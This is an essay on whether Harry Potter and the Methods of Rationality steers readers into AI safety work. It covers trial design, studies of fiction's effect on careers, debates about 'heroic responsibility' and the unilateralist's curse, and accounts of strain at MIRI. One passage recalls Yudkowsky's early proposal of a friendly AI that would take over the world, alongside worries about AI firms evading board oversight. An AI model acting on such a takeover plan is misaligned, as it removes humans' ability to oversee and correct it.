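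By January 2025, the novel had gone to about 1,500 winners of Russian or international olympiads in mathematics, computer science, physics, biology or chemistry. More than 60 of them held medals from the international olympiads in mathematics or informatics. Samin had contact details for them all, but in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, he wrote that he had no time to do anything with the list and that other Russian-speaking effective altruists were busy too. The only follow-up had been an email to some of those still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers. A couple of them became fellows.

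Samin was asking for someone to contact olympiad winners about the dangers of AI, starting with the international medallists. One LessWrong reader said this "screams 'cult tactic'" and asked whether effective altruists should hunt for valuable people or help with valuable projects. Samin answered that he wanted capable people to learn about what was probably humanity's most important problem and be able to work on it if they chose. On the EA Forum, two former International Mathematical Olympiad medallists disagreed about the plan. One doubted that olympiad winners were an especially useful audience and saw no value in giving the novel to potential alignment researchers. The other had come to AI safety partly through reading HPMOR ten years earlier and found the idea extremely reasonable.

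In the same discussion, Samin claimed that almost everyone of Russian origin who works on AI safety got into it because of HPMOR. He called this anecdotal, though he knows a lot of them. But the book is very popular among Russian students who might do such work. If 90% of Russian-born safety researchers have read it, and 90% of equally gifted Russians in other fields have too, readers are no more likely than non-readers to go into AI safety. If only half of those in other fields have read it, readers are nine times as likely, though some of that difference could come from the kind of person who enjoys the book. His claim doesn't include a figure for the people who read HPMOR and did something else.

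Samin also mentioned an informatics gold medallist who had recently got in touch and was working through ARENA, a course that teaches practical skills for AI safety research, including how to train models and examine their internals. One student is weak evidence, but Samin's best recent example of a promising reader was preparing for empirical work.

In May 2026, Samin published readers' opinions in *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR*. More than half of those who rated the book gave it 10 out of 10. He had asked the AI model Claude to turn his statistics into a web page, and warned that some details other than the data might be wrong. The post gives no response rate, so the result may not reflect everyone who received a book. For example, if 300 of the 1,500 recipients replied and 160 of them gave full marks, that would be 53% of the replies but only 11% of the recipients.

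The recipients had also asked for their copies, sometimes because they had already read the story and liked it. So the ratings show that HPMOR has many enthusiastic readers among Russia's best young scientists, which makes it plausible that the book influenced some of them. They don't show that anyone changed career, or even that receiving the book made anyone enthusiastic about it. About 5,500 copies had not yet been given out.

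### How many students a trial would need

Would a proper trial have settled the matter? As an invented example, suppose that 0.5% of students like Samin's would go into AI safety research without the book, and that receiving it doubles their chances. The expected number of researchers would be 15 among 1,500 recipients, compared with 7.5 in a control group of 1,500 similar students who got nothing.

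Chance can easily hide a difference that small. With rare events, the standard error of the difference, which is roughly how far chance tends to move it from its expected value, is about the square root of the sum of the two expected counts. Here that is √(7.5 + 15), or 4.7, so the expected difference of 7.5 is about 1.6 standard errors. Researchers usually want about 2 before they rule out luck, so this trial would detect a book that really doubled the number of recruits only about one time in three.

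Samin had no second group of 1,500, but he could have sent books to a random 750 of the students he did have. Even if the book doubled recruitment, the expected difference between the two halves would have been only 1.1 standard errors. He would have needed about 4,700 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. He had just about enough leftover copies for that, but to find 9,400 students he would have had to go well beyond olympiad winners, to students who would probably be less likely to enter the field. If the book increased recruitment by only a fifth, each group would have needed about 86,000 students.

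HPMOR is also free online, so the control group could read it too. Suppose half of the students given a copy read it, 30% of the other students read it, and reading it doubles the chance of entering the field. With 1,500 students in each group, about 11.3 recipients and 9.8 of the others would become researchers, so the trial would have to detect a difference of one or two people.

An effect on research style would be even harder to detect. If 60% of the researchers from the book group did theory, compared with 30% of those from the control group, a study would need about 40 researchers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If 0.5% of control students became researchers, the control group would need 8,000 students. The organisers would also need to ask students how they preferred to work before giving out the books, to help them tell whether the book attracted people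 who already preferred theory or changed how they worked.

These numbers help explain why people on both sides of the 2019 argument were so confident. If giving a book to an olympiad contestant raised the chance of a career in AI safety by half a percentage point, Yagudin's $28,000 would have produced about three extra researchers at roughly $8,600 each, less than the fund paid Turner for part of a doctorate. If the effect were a hundredth as large, each recruit would have cost about $860,000. Habryka's impressions and the critic's doubts were compatible with either figure.

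A trial could have measured more common events much sooner. Suppose that 10% of the students would apply to a summer programme or take an introductory course on alignment within two years, and that the book raised this to 15%. With 750 students in each group, the difference would be about 2.9 standard errors, which is fairly convincing. Samin could have run this test without refusing anyone a book, by sending half the copies immediately and the rest two years later. If he had asked every student, he would also have heard from those who disliked Harry and lost interest in the subject.

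### Dana Scully and women in science

Hardly anyone has run an experiment on whether fiction changes careers, so people often cite the "Scully effect" instead. It is named after Dana Scully, the sceptical doctor and FBI agent in the television series *The X-Files*, which first ran from 1993 to 2002. *The "Scully Effect"* (2024), from the Geena Davis Institute, surveyed 2,021 American women aged 25 or over in February 2018. Among women who had seen at least eight episodes, 24% had worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 16% of those who had seen fewer. Among women working in those fields, 63% said Scully had been a role model.

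These results would look much the same if Scully had influenced nobody and girls who already liked science had been more likely to watch a programme about a scientist, so they don't confirm the report's conclusion that she inspired women to become scientists. In an invented group of 1,000 women, 400 watched regularly. As girls, 140 of these viewers and 90 of the other 600 women liked science. Half of the girls who liked science became scientists, as did a tenth of those who didn't, whether or not they watched the programme. That gives 96 scientists among the 400 viewers (24%) and 96 among the other 600 (16%), the same percentages as in the survey.

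Some of the women probably started their careers before they saw the series. About 71% of the sample were at least 40 years old, and a woman of 50 would have been about 25 when the series began. The participants had volunteered for an online panel, and the researchers deliberately included extra scientists and extra viewers, then weighted the results to match the population. They counted a difference as statistically significant if chance would produce it up to one time in ten, a looser standard than the usual one in twenty. 21st Century Fox, the company behind the series, was one of the three organisations that carried out the study.

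The women's own statements are better evidence because they at least describe an influence, but they have the same weakness as researchers' recollections of HPMOR. The report lists the familiar picture of the scientist as a lone, awkward man among the things that keep women out of science. If that is right, HPMOR, a story about a brilliant, difficult boy, could put some readers off while it attracts others. The girls in Kyiv would have been a good group in which to test this.

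### A chess film and national exams

*Role models in movies* (Riley, 2021) reports the kind of experiment that nobody has run with HPMOR. The economist Emma Riley took about 1,500 secondary school students in Kampala, Uganda, to the cinema in October 2016, shortly before their national exams. An assistant drew each student's ticket from an opaque bag. Just over half saw *Queen of Katwe*, the true story of Phiona Mutesi, a girl from the city's slums who becomes a chess champion. The others saw *Miss Peregrine's Home for Peculiar Children*, a fantasy adventure. Most of the students had rarely or never been to a cinema, so without the second film, Riley couldn't have separated the effect of Phiona's story from the excitement of the outing.

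The younger students, who were about 17, took their exams a week later. Of those who had seen the fantasy film, 27% failed mathematics. Watching *Queen of Katwe* instead reduced the failure rate by 11 percentage points and raised the average mathematics mark by 0.11 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the marks are spread). It made no difference to English marks or to the total score across all subjects. The older students took their exams a month later, and the film improved their overall results by 0.13 standard deviations. Girls gained most in the compulsory mathematics or computing papers, especially if they hadn't chosen to specialise in science.

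Some effects seem to have lasted much longer than a week. Among the younger girls, 21% of those who saw the fantasy film were still at school for the final exams two years later, and *Queen of Katwe* raised that share by about 11 percentage points. Among the older girls, it raised university admission by about 12 percentage points, from 25%. Riley thinks the university results are too large and imprecise to be more than suggestive. Every group in her study saw a film, so the differences could in principle have arisen because the fantasy film made its audience do worse, though she considers this unlikely.

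Two hours of fiction, or at least dramatised fact, can therefore change what young people do next. Students were assigned to films by tickets drawn from a bag, so the difference can't come from ambitious students choosing the more inspiring one. The result makes Turner's account of how HPMOR affected him easier to believe. It also removes one reason for dismissing book giveaways, the belief that no story could affect someone's education.

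The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Everyone in Riley's trial watched a film to the end in a cinema, while a student who receives HPMOR has to choose to keep reading it for weeks. Riley also measured common outcomes. More than a quarter of the younger students were failing mathematics, so she could detect an improvement with about 730 of them, and she could get results for nearly all of them from exam records. Very few students become alignment researchers, and those who do may take ten years.

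The students were also very different from olympiad winners. In the younger group, the film helped those who had done worse than average in a practice exam, cutting their failure rate in mathematics from 54% to 26%. It had no detectable effect on the better half, though the older students improved more evenly. The gap in the younger group may be because a week's extra work can turn a fail into a pass more easily than a good mark into an excellent one. But Riley also suggests that Phiona changed what struggling girls thought was possible for people like them. A boy with a gold medal in mathematics already knows that he can do hard things, so HPMOR would have to influence him differently, by persuading him to spend his talent on a particular problem.

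Riley couldn't establish how the film produced its effect, because she had exam and admission records but no surveys of the students' hopes or beliefs. The results are consistent with either higher ambitions or a weaker belief that girls can't do mathematics. In the film, Phiona relies on a coach, a chess club that first attracts her with free food, and a school that must admit her before she can compete. A story can evidently make people more ambitious without telling them to rely only on themselves.

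Riley also checked which subjects the younger students chose if they stayed at school. Seeing *Queen of Katwe*, a film about a brilliant chess player, had kept more girls in education, but it did not make students detectably more likely to take mathematics. The estimate for girls was positive, but the sample was small.

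## Arguments for and against heroic responsibility

LessWrong users and effective altruists have argued for more than a decade, most fully in 2014 and 2025, about whether heroic responsibility is good for a field of research. A trial showing that HPMOR makes readers take on more responsibility wouldn't have answered that question. Their objections about teamwork and exhaustion directly concern how people do research. The most alarming objection, that self-appointed heroes will make decisions affecting everyone, is much more about power.

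### Problems that belong to nobody

On 4 November 2025 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, posted an essay called "Heroic Responsibility" on LessWrong, after noticing that the site had no essay explaining the idea to newcomers. He imagines owning a car dealership that has sold a car with a faulty part. The sales department hands the complaint to the legal department, which hands it to the garage, which can't find a replacement and hands it back. No department has the job of dealing with it, so the job falls to the owner, who loses money if nobody does it. If he hires Bob to send out advertisements and Bob doesn't, that is the owner's problem too. He has the same responsibility when the staff of an outside agency pass his complaints around in the same way.

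His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Organisations divide work into jobs. Some problems fall between the jobs, and others land with someone who won't solve them.
2. Those problems stay unsolved unless somebody takes them on without being told to.
3. You have noticed one of them, and you care whether anyone solves it.
4. You should therefore treat it as yours until it is solved, whoever's job it is on paper.

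Several readers thought a business owner was a poor example, since everybody already expects owners to look after their businesses. One suggested E. D. Morel instead, who in 1891 was a clerk at a British shipping company. He noticed that its ships carried guns and manacles to the Congo and came back with rubber and other goods, and he worked out that people there were being robbed at gunpoint. Investigating this was not part of his job, and neither was stopping it, but he made it his mission to expose the abuses.

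Morel's story supports the first two steps very well. His employers profited from the trade, so they had little reason to look into it, and the people running the Congo were committing the crimes. The story is weaker support for working alone. Morel noticed the problem on his own, but he needed missionaries and a British consul to tell him what was happening in the Congo, and in 1904 he helped to found the Congo Reform Association, which campaigned for years.

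Yudkowsky gave a more domestic example in 2014. His partner became depressed every winter, and commercial lamps for the condition hadn't helped enough. He had arranged for her to spend the winter in Chile and ordered 25 LED bulbs to build her an artificial sky. She would come home in mid-February, a month before the equinox, which left time for a fair test. He wrote that huge numbers of people have the same condition, yet he didn't see them trying either remedy. Another reader had "basically 'cured'" his own winter depression by painting his ceiling light blue. Both experiments were cheap, and Yudkowsky would have lost little more than the price of the bulbs if they had failed.

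The argument offers no way to choose which problems to take on. One reader pointed out that the world contains countless problems nobody will solve, and that it would be absurd if all of them were his job. Others answered that you choose a problem first, and only then become responsible for every part of it. That makes the idea more reasonable, but leaves the most important decision to the reader. Someone who has taken on AI alignment could apply the rule equally well to a theorem or a series of experiments.

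Bad people can take heroic responsibility too. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* compares Martin Luther King, who could have decided that he was only one minister in one church, with Osama bin Laden, who could have decided that leading a holy war wasn't his job. Campaigners for new housing and the neighbours who will do anything to block it may feel equally responsible. One reader replied that following through on your beliefs still shows moral strength, but that people are also to blame if they don't check carefully whether they are right.

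### Hospitals and other teams

Dixon-Luinenburg, who later wrote "The Importance of Sidekicks", started the longest discussion of how heroic responsibility affects teams with a 2014 essay, written soon after she began working as a nurse. She quoted Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, on his time as a junior doctor. He sees an unusual result and asks a specialist, who recommends a technetium scan without knowing how to perform one. A nurse takes the patient to the scanner without knowing why. A technician produces a number, a second specialist names a drug, a pharmacist works out the dose, and another nurse gives it. The patient gets better even though nobody in the chain understands the whole process.

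She worried about how heroic responsibility would affect colleagues who were already competent and cared about their work. She predicted that if she told them about it, they would feel she looked down on them and go back to what they were doing. If they accepted it, they might burn out. She decided not to tell them, although she had adopted the idea herself and expected to leave nursing because of it.

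According to the objection, a hospital works because people do their own part and trust others to do theirs. Someone who feels responsible for the whole hospital will keep interfering with other people's work, so a hospital full of such people would work less well. A commenter wrote that patients' health should never depend on "one person choosing to be heroic". Another thought the idea would destroy accountability, because if everyone is responsible for everything, you can't blame Alice for a mistake without also blaming Bob for not stopping her.

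Dixon-Luinenburg's account of her own job describes checks that a hero might damage. The doctor can turn down a treatment she suggests, the pharmacist will query an order that looks wrong, and a nurse can refuse to carry it out. If each of three people independently misses one dangerous order in 20, only one in 8,000 will get past all of them. A confident person who gets round the other two brings the risk back up to one in 20. But if each of the three also wrongly blocks one good order in 20, the checks will hold up about 14% of good orders.

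Defenders replied that using the team well is part of the duty. One wrote that heroic responsibility means using whatever resources you have, and that institutions, norms and powerful people are among the most valuable. Another argued that if stopping the hospital's normal operations would do more harm than good, your heroic responsibility is to keep quiet and watch other people make terrible mistakes.

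That reading largely resolves the objection, but it also removes most of what made the idea distinctive, because heroic responsibility then amounts to doing whatever has the best consequences. One critic made a good case for judging it as a slogan instead, by what people do after hearing it. "Get the job done no matter what" sounds like an instruction to do the job yourself. He preferred *subsidiarity*, the principle that the people closest to a problem and best equipped for it should act first, while everyone else supports them and steps in only if they can't cope. Under that principle, three students who have seen the same bullying would at least know which of them should act.

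The critic conceded that the slogan could help someone who reports a serious crime to his superiors and lets the matter drop when they do nothing. But he thought such people usually feel responsible enough already and instead lack a sense of when the system is likely to fail and what to do if it does. Telling them that everything is their fault would not teach them either of these things.

The case of one of Dixon-Luinenburg's patients shows that caring more does not necessarily produce a better plan. He had heart failure and failing kidneys, and he was struggling to breathe. Drugs to remove the water from his lungs could destroy his remaining kidney function, dialysis required him to lie still, and anything that calmed him would weaken his breathing. The doctor put off connecting him to a ventilator because it would probably mean six months in hospital. Dixon-Luinenburg watched him suffer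 for 12-hour shifts, while the doctor saw him for five minutes at a time. She kept hoping for an option that nobody had thought of, but couldn't find one. She concluded that she and the doctor had disagreed mainly about how much the extra days of pain mattered. Another commenter suspected that the doctor's longer experience had taught him to give more weight to the dangers of a long hospital stay.

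A programmer in the discussion had met the unhelpful kind of hero at work, a new arrival who wants to switch to another programming language without noticing how much work that would create. This newcomer believes he is the only responsible person on the team, and doesn't notice that its leader has spent the weekend before a deadline fixing thousands of lines of other people's code. Dixon-Luinenburg said she didn't have this problem; she was nearly always underconfident and constantly asked for help. The same speech could encourage a timid nurse to question a doctor and make an arrogant programmer even harder to work with.

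Other readers distinguished between heroism that deals with a rare exception, heroism that changes a bad system, and routine heroism that keeps a bad system going, which managers call firefighting. If nurses always stay late to cover for missing staff, the hospital has less reason to hire anybody, so the nurses' sense of responsibility helps preserve the shortage.

### The unilateralist's curse

In a hospital, several people usually have to agree before anything drastic happens. In settings where one person can act without anyone's agreement, well-meaning people become more dangerous as their number grows, for reasons Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

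Suppose that 20 research groups have each discovered something that would do more harm than good if anyone published it. All 20 want what is best for the world, and each will publish only if it judges that publication would help. Each has a probability p = 0.05 of misjudging this, independently of the others. One group judges correctly with probability 0.95, so all n groups do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that somebody publishes is therefore

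1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If each of 20 groups is right 95% of the time, the harmful thing still happens 64% of the time. The figure would be 23% with five groups and 92% with 50. The most optimistic group decides for everyone, and that group is likely to be more optimistic when there are more groups.

Bostrom and colleagues use a slightly richer model, in which each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. If the action's harm equals one standard deviation of those errors, each person has about a 16% chance of thinking it good, and in a group of four the chance that someone acts is about 50%. The curse also applies in reverse when any one person can block something. In Norse myth, the goddess Hel would have released the dead god Baldr if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused.

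One of Bostrom and colleagues' real-world examples closely resembles the arguments for racing to build AI. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might start a chain reaction, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which according to the paper set off the British atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim to know whether he was wrong to speak. They are more confident that Thomas Austin was wrong to release a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 for hunting.

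A conscientious person can start by talking to the others, and a majority vote is better still. In the example with 20 groups, a vote would go wrong only if at least 11 made the same mistake, which would happen about once in two billion times. People who can't communicate can still protect themselves by considering that, if they are the only one willing to act, everyone else has looked at the question and decided against it. In one version of the model, where actions are as likely to be good as bad, two people in this position should each act only if their estimate of the action's value is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation.

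All these figures depend on people making their mistakes independently, and readers of the same novel and essays don't. Suppose all 20 groups based their view of the discovery on one argument by Yudkowsky that has a 5% chance of being wrong. Then either all of them publish or none does, so the risk falls from 64% to 5%. But a vote no longer helps, because the majority is wrong whenever anyone is. A close-knit community is therefore less likely to produce one rogue hero than the formula implies, and more likely to make a shared mistake that nobody inside it notices.

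A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". The commenter gave the example of a group in which 90% of people take their opinion from one guru, and the other 10% follow many different gurus who all think he is wrong. The minority may then be better evidence than the majority. A community's votes are poor evidence unless it has people who form their own views.

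The essay argues that people have far more to fear from conformity than from lone heroes. Its examples of people who did good against the wishes of those around them include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who told doctors to wash their hands. It says people already have plenty of reasons not to step out of line, including loyalty to friends, loss of funding and prison, and a general principle of conformity would only add another. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have improved history, though they suspect that people remember successful mavericks better than failed ones.

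Whether heroic responsibility is a good idea depends largely on whether mistakes can be undone. One reader of the essay thought that unilateral action is good up to a point where it suddenly becomes bad, and that technology is now reaching that point. Another replied that people in every age could have said the same. Tubman and Semmelweis would not have endangered everyone if they had been wrong, but a company that releases an AI it can't control might.

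### AI companies and their boards

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime LessWrong writer, applied this worry to AI companies in 2025. An earlier commenter had pointed out that if many people take heroic responsibility for their own values, a few with destructive values could ruin things for everybody, because destroying is easier than helping. Dai extended the point to people whose values are fine but whose beliefs are biased.

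1. People are biased towards believing that the world needs them in charge, and they can't easily overcome this, because evolution gave them a strong drive for status and power.
2. Boards, courts and the separation of powers limit the damage that biased people can do.
3. Heroic responsibility implies that you should ignore these checks when they stop you getting the job done. It also makes it harder to criticise others for ignoring them, since the critics have given up the moral high ground.
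4. Spreading the idea is therefore irresponsible.

Dai thought this was already happening, with several companies racing to build superintelligence, each thinking or saying that it must do so to save the world, and none asking the rest of humanity. He also thought the idea would seem to justify Sam Altman in fighting OpenAI's board when it tried to dismiss him in 2023, if Altman believed the board was obstructing his mission. That dispute briefly put Emmett Shear in charge of OpenAI. Dai blamed heroic responsibility "or something equivalent" that might have nothing to do with Yudkowsky, and he didn't say that these people got the idea from HPMOR.

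One commenter replied that the companies' leaders want power, which is different from taking responsibility. The commenter had the impression that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, were after global influence, and that for Altman the desire for power came first. The commenter suggested that people who feel responsible for a problem stay with it long after others have given up, and often turn down money and prestige because they have no use for them, while people who want power move to whatever problem currently brings rewards. The commenter also argued that a billion dollars can buy almost anything and so attracts people who want to manipulate its owner, whereas Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false, was in a position to affect one kind of decision and very little else.

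The distinction is useful, but outsiders would struggle to apply it. Someone who founds an AI company to keep the technology out of worse hands will have stayed with one problem for years and also become extremely rich. Dai asked how anyone could tell the difference, and whether it would matter if power corrupted both kinds of people in the end. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky, who coined the phrase, had originally proposed building a friendly AI that would take over the world and make it safe, a plan similar to what his institute later called a pivotal act. Dai asked what had gone wrong, if the idea was sound and its own author had misapplied it.

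Another defender argued that Yudkowsky's version forbids the behaviour Dai feared, because his characters accept limits on what they will do to win. The narrator of *Project Lawful* says of its hero, Keltham, that his "deontology", the rules he keeps whatever the consequences, "is not for sale at the price point of failure". McGonagall's rule for emergencies requires her to accept any sacrifice herself, which is very different from imposing sacrifices on others. On this view, heroic responsibility obliges you to win without breaking ethical rules or fooling yourself. The defender added that chief executives who believe in their companies commonly resist being removed, even without a special philosophy.

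He was right about Yudkowsky's writing as a whole, but those limits aren't in the speech that people quote. Dai answered that this sort of misuse is predictable. He argued that people shouldn't spread ideas that others will use to justify grabbing power, just as they shouldn't build an AI that others will predictably misuse, even if it does what its makers intended.

Some readers thought this argument proved too much. One said that bad people can also use clear reasoning to do harm, and they won't give it up if good people do. Dai replied that he was objecting because the idea damages existing protections, not to warn bad people. Someone else suggested keeping heroic responsibility but adding a rule against anything a notable group of people would consider very harmful. Dai called that untried and possibly unworkable. His opponent doubted that boards and similar checks were making much difference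 in the race.

In the earlier discussion, a commenter had raised a more basic difficulty. If you decide always to follow a code, even when breaking it seems better, you have still used your own judgement to choose the code. Nobody can avoid that, but people can choose in calm moments to bind themselves against later temptation, as Harry had to under the Unbreakable Vow. Dai's argument requires only that people can do this.

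Dai's reasoning is a strong warning but a weak explanation of the race. Money and rivalry would push companies to hurry even if nobody in them had heard of Harry's speech. Nobody in the exchange named a company leader who had used the idea to justify a decision. And if similar ideas arise without Yudkowsky's help, retiring his phrase would change little. The problem is so persistent because of reasoning that one reader offered as a joke: all these would-be heroes are going to doom us, so it's up to me to take a stand against them.

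A commenter in the same discussion feared that if you keep telling an audience to do whatever they believe is good, someone unstable will hear it. The commenter gave the example of the Zizians, a fringe group that prosecutors have linked to several killings.

### Overreach and exhaustion

Heroic responsibility can also do the most harm to the person who accepts it. Taken literally, Harry's rule makes you at fault for every death in the world, or about 1.8 per second. One critic, who had an anxiety disorder, thought this made the rule useless to people like him. He put the share of adults with such disorders at between 10% and 18%. They already blame themselves for things they can't control, so they learn nothing new from the speech. A defender who had also struggled with anxiety had reached the opposite conclusion. He had stopped trusting institutions to take care of things, but he had also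 learned that taking on too much is as irresponsible as neglect.

Another reader found the idea "immensely toxic" in a friendship with someone who threatened suicide and said that it would be his fault. He escaped only by deciding that she was responsible for her own life. Others told him that heroic responsibility covers only what you choose to take on, so nobody can force it on you. He answered, fairly, that Harry says "always", which leaves no room for that exception.

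One commenter recommended keeping the division of credit or blame separate from the decision to act. The *Shapley value*, from game theory, is an exact way to make that division. It gives each person the average of what they would add on joining a project, taken over every order in which people could join one at a time. If three students see some bullying, and a report from any one of them would stop it, whoever comes first adds everything and the other two add nothing. Each comes first in a third of the possible orders, so each has a share of one third. Harry's rule would give each of them the whole, or 300% in total. That is false as a belief about who deserves the blame, but privately resolving to act as if nobody else will can still be useful, because it stops all three from waiting for one another.

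Crossman's *Does Somebody Have To, and Will Somebody Else*, a speech for one of the rationalist community's winter solstice gatherings, takes its title from a line the community likes to quote from a novel, "Somebody has to and no one else will." Crossman suggests checking both halves of the line before acting on it. The first question is whether somebody really has to act, since it's all right if nobody fixes some problems, such as a badly organised book review. The second is whether anybody else will. At least one rationalist had recently volunteered to catch dysentery in a medical trial, which Crossman finds admirable, but he thinks others would have come forward if the volunteers had refused. Crossman links the habit of skipping these questions to the amount of burnout in the community, but wants people to keep the idea for occasions when somebody does have to act and nobody else will.

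Overreach can also waste effort, as effective altruists argued after one of them told a retreat for university organisers that the movement needed more heroic responsibility. In one critic's invented example, 100 people who each solve 1% of a problem solve all of it, but if each tries to solve the whole problem and manages 0.01%, together they solve only 1%. The critic thought that people who feel responsible for everything cut corners, leave useful jobs because those jobs won't fix the whole problem, and talk themselves into long shots by imagining a 1% chance of success when it is more like 0.0001%. The critic also thought they undervalue management, routine operations and maintenance, whose benefits are harder to explain than those of a research breakthrough.

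The organiser answered that he had never met anyone who left a good job because it wouldn't solve everything. He thought people do far more harm by neglecting problems than by attacking them too boldly, and that the harm from neglect is harder to see. He attributed the disagreement to different views of how well things will go if nobody does anything unusual, and of how easy it is to do good rather than harm. Both sides relied on their impressions of the people around them. Another reader doubted that talks could create heroic responsibility, since he had been more driven than his siblings at age ten. If he is right, speeches like Harry's mostly attract people who already feel this way, as Soares did.

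### Who pays for the mistake

The unilateralist's curse and Dai's argument apply when one person's mistake can harm others. A researcher who spends five years on a mistaken theory mostly wastes those five years. When failures are this harmless, the field might even benefit from having many independent heroes, because one success is enough for everybody, as it was in HPMOR's final exam. The chance that at least one of them succeeds rises with their number, by the same formula that makes them dangerous when any of them could release something harmful.

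So both arguments are reasons for caution for anyone who wants to publish a discovery that could speed up dangerous AI, start a company to build it first, or use a powerful system without asking anyone, but neither is a reason for alignment researchers to avoid solitary theory or contrarian projects. Theorists and experimenters can both face such decisions, though an experimenter at a large AI company is probably closer to facing one.

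The objection about teams is the most relevant to research style. A reader who learns from Harry that other people can't be relied on has a reason to choose work that doesn't depend on them, and in alignment that has usually meant theory. Another reason, noticed by a commenter in the nursing discussion, is that it is easier to be heroic about a task that needs doing only once, such as inventing a technology that makes the world safe, than about caring for patients every day. A mathematical solution to alignment would need to be found only once, whereas a team that tests AI models has to start again with each new model, and much of its work is the maintenance that would-be heroes are said to undervalue.

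Feeling responsible for the whole result can also make someone a better colleague. In the 2025 discussion, one reader pointed out that the most valuable employees are often those who finish a task without being chased. Experimental teams need people who will check the data a third time, even when it was someone else's job and the paper could go out without it. The ethos pushes people towards solitary work mainly when they combine it with Harry's low opinion of everyone else.

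Either kind of researcher could become exhausted, since nobody can say when the work of making AI safe is finished. The risk may be greater for a theorist working alone, because a researcher who runs experiments with colleagues can see a result by the end of the week and let someone else take over when they need a rest.

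## Reports of harm in groups that shared the ethos

Jessica Taylor, a theorist at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, came to feel that solving the alignment problem was "uniquely my job". In October 2017 she had a psychotic episode in which she believed she had destroyed large parts of the world. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) describes how her sense of duty grew and what else was happening around her. Her former colleagues dispute parts of this account. HPMOR plays no part in it.

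### Taylor's time at MIRI

After earning a master's degree in computer science at Stanford, Taylor could have done machine-learning research at Google for more money. She chose MIRI because she thought alignment mattered more and wanted to work with ambitious people who took Yudkowsky's Sequences seriously. She had reached several of the ideas in the Sequences on her own, so she already had a taste for abstract problems before she read them. She enjoyed the work at MIRI and did some of her best research there.

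The mood changed in early 2017. At a conference that year, another guest remarked on a "short timelines bug", because a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 15 years. MIRI's leaders also came to expect it sooner, and MIRI grew much more secretive. Researchers were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on. They were to tell an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. When Taylor considered publishing her own estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, people discouraged her because they thought open discussion would make it arrive sooner.

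She didn't expect it soon, and someone in the community told her this meant she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging how to reason. She adds that Yudkowsky would reject that argument. Several people said the world would have had no real chance without him. They also said MIRI could outpace everyone else because its staff were "actually trying". Yudkowsky had drawn much the same distinction in his essay "Trying to Try".

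Taylor remembers taking on more and more responsibility as she noticed ways other people weren't up to the task. Harry reasons similarly after Hermione's death. But Taylor says MIRI didn't overwork her. The pressure came from the harm she thought a mistake would do. She writes that after she had heard for more than a year that a blog post might help destroy the world, it was hardly surprising that she came to believe she could destroy it with subtle movements of her mind.

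The episode involved psychedelic drugs, which she had taken to try to fix several deep problems at once. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more weeks in a halfway house, then was severely depressed for months. For several days she hardly moved, because she was afraid that moving would hurt the people around her. She knew of at least three other people in the immediate circle around MIRI and CFAR who had entered psychiatric hospitals, at least one of whom had worked at MIRI for a significant time.

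Even so, Taylor doesn't regret turning Google down, and she doubts that Google or a university would have been better for her. She believes her own work is rare and important, so she doesn't object to others believing the same of theirs. But she thinks the belief does harm when it makes a group stop learning from outsiders, or pushes people to attempt (or pretend to attempt) things beyond their abilities.

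### Her colleagues' replies

Soares, who was running MIRI at the time, replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood some of their conversations. She had written that he said the world needed a plan, such as using a limited AI to design the technology for copying a human mind into a computer, after which a small group could take control. He answered that this was only his best concrete example and he had no great confidence in it. He also said that by "we" he had meant humanity, not MIRI. Taylor added his correction to her post. A listener who already felt personally responsible for the future could easily have taken "we" to mean that the job was theirs.

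Others objected to Taylor's comparison of MIRI and CFAR with Leverage Research, which tried to develop a complete theory of human psychology. Taylor had written her post after Zoe Curzi described the lasting harm she had suffered at Leverage. Taylor claimed that most of what was bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. Anna Salamon, who had led CFAR, at first said that Taylor had spoken for her. When colleagues protested, Salamon agreed that Leverage had been worse. She guessed that a typical American would be at least ten times more horrified by life on Leverage's psychology team in 2018 and 2019 than by life at MIRI or CFAR. But she also said CFAR had hurt some people. An early, peripheral member of staff had left for a mental institution, for reasons that plausibly included stress at work as well as an existing condition.

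People disagreed about *debugging*, in which one person questions another at length to find and fix faults in their thinking. Taylor says that people with power did it to those below them. A former colleague of Salamon's remembered it as rare, voluntary and fairly mutual, and said CFAR had trained its workshop mentors to avoid causing psychological harm. Salamon thought this account made the practice sound better than it had been. Another person from CFAR said that friendships outside the community had grown stronger during those years, whereas Taylor had drifted away from old friends and family.

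Scott Alexander gave a different explanation. He wrote that most or all of the people in the cluster had links to Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI who had become a fierce critic of it, or to a group around a blogger called Ziz. In Alexander's view, Vassar's circle made people paranoid about MIRI and encouraged them to take drugs. Vassar disagreed, and after the two talked, Alexander added an update saying they agreed that a group of related psychoses had occurred around 2017 in one part of the community, but that Vassar might not have been a central member of that part.

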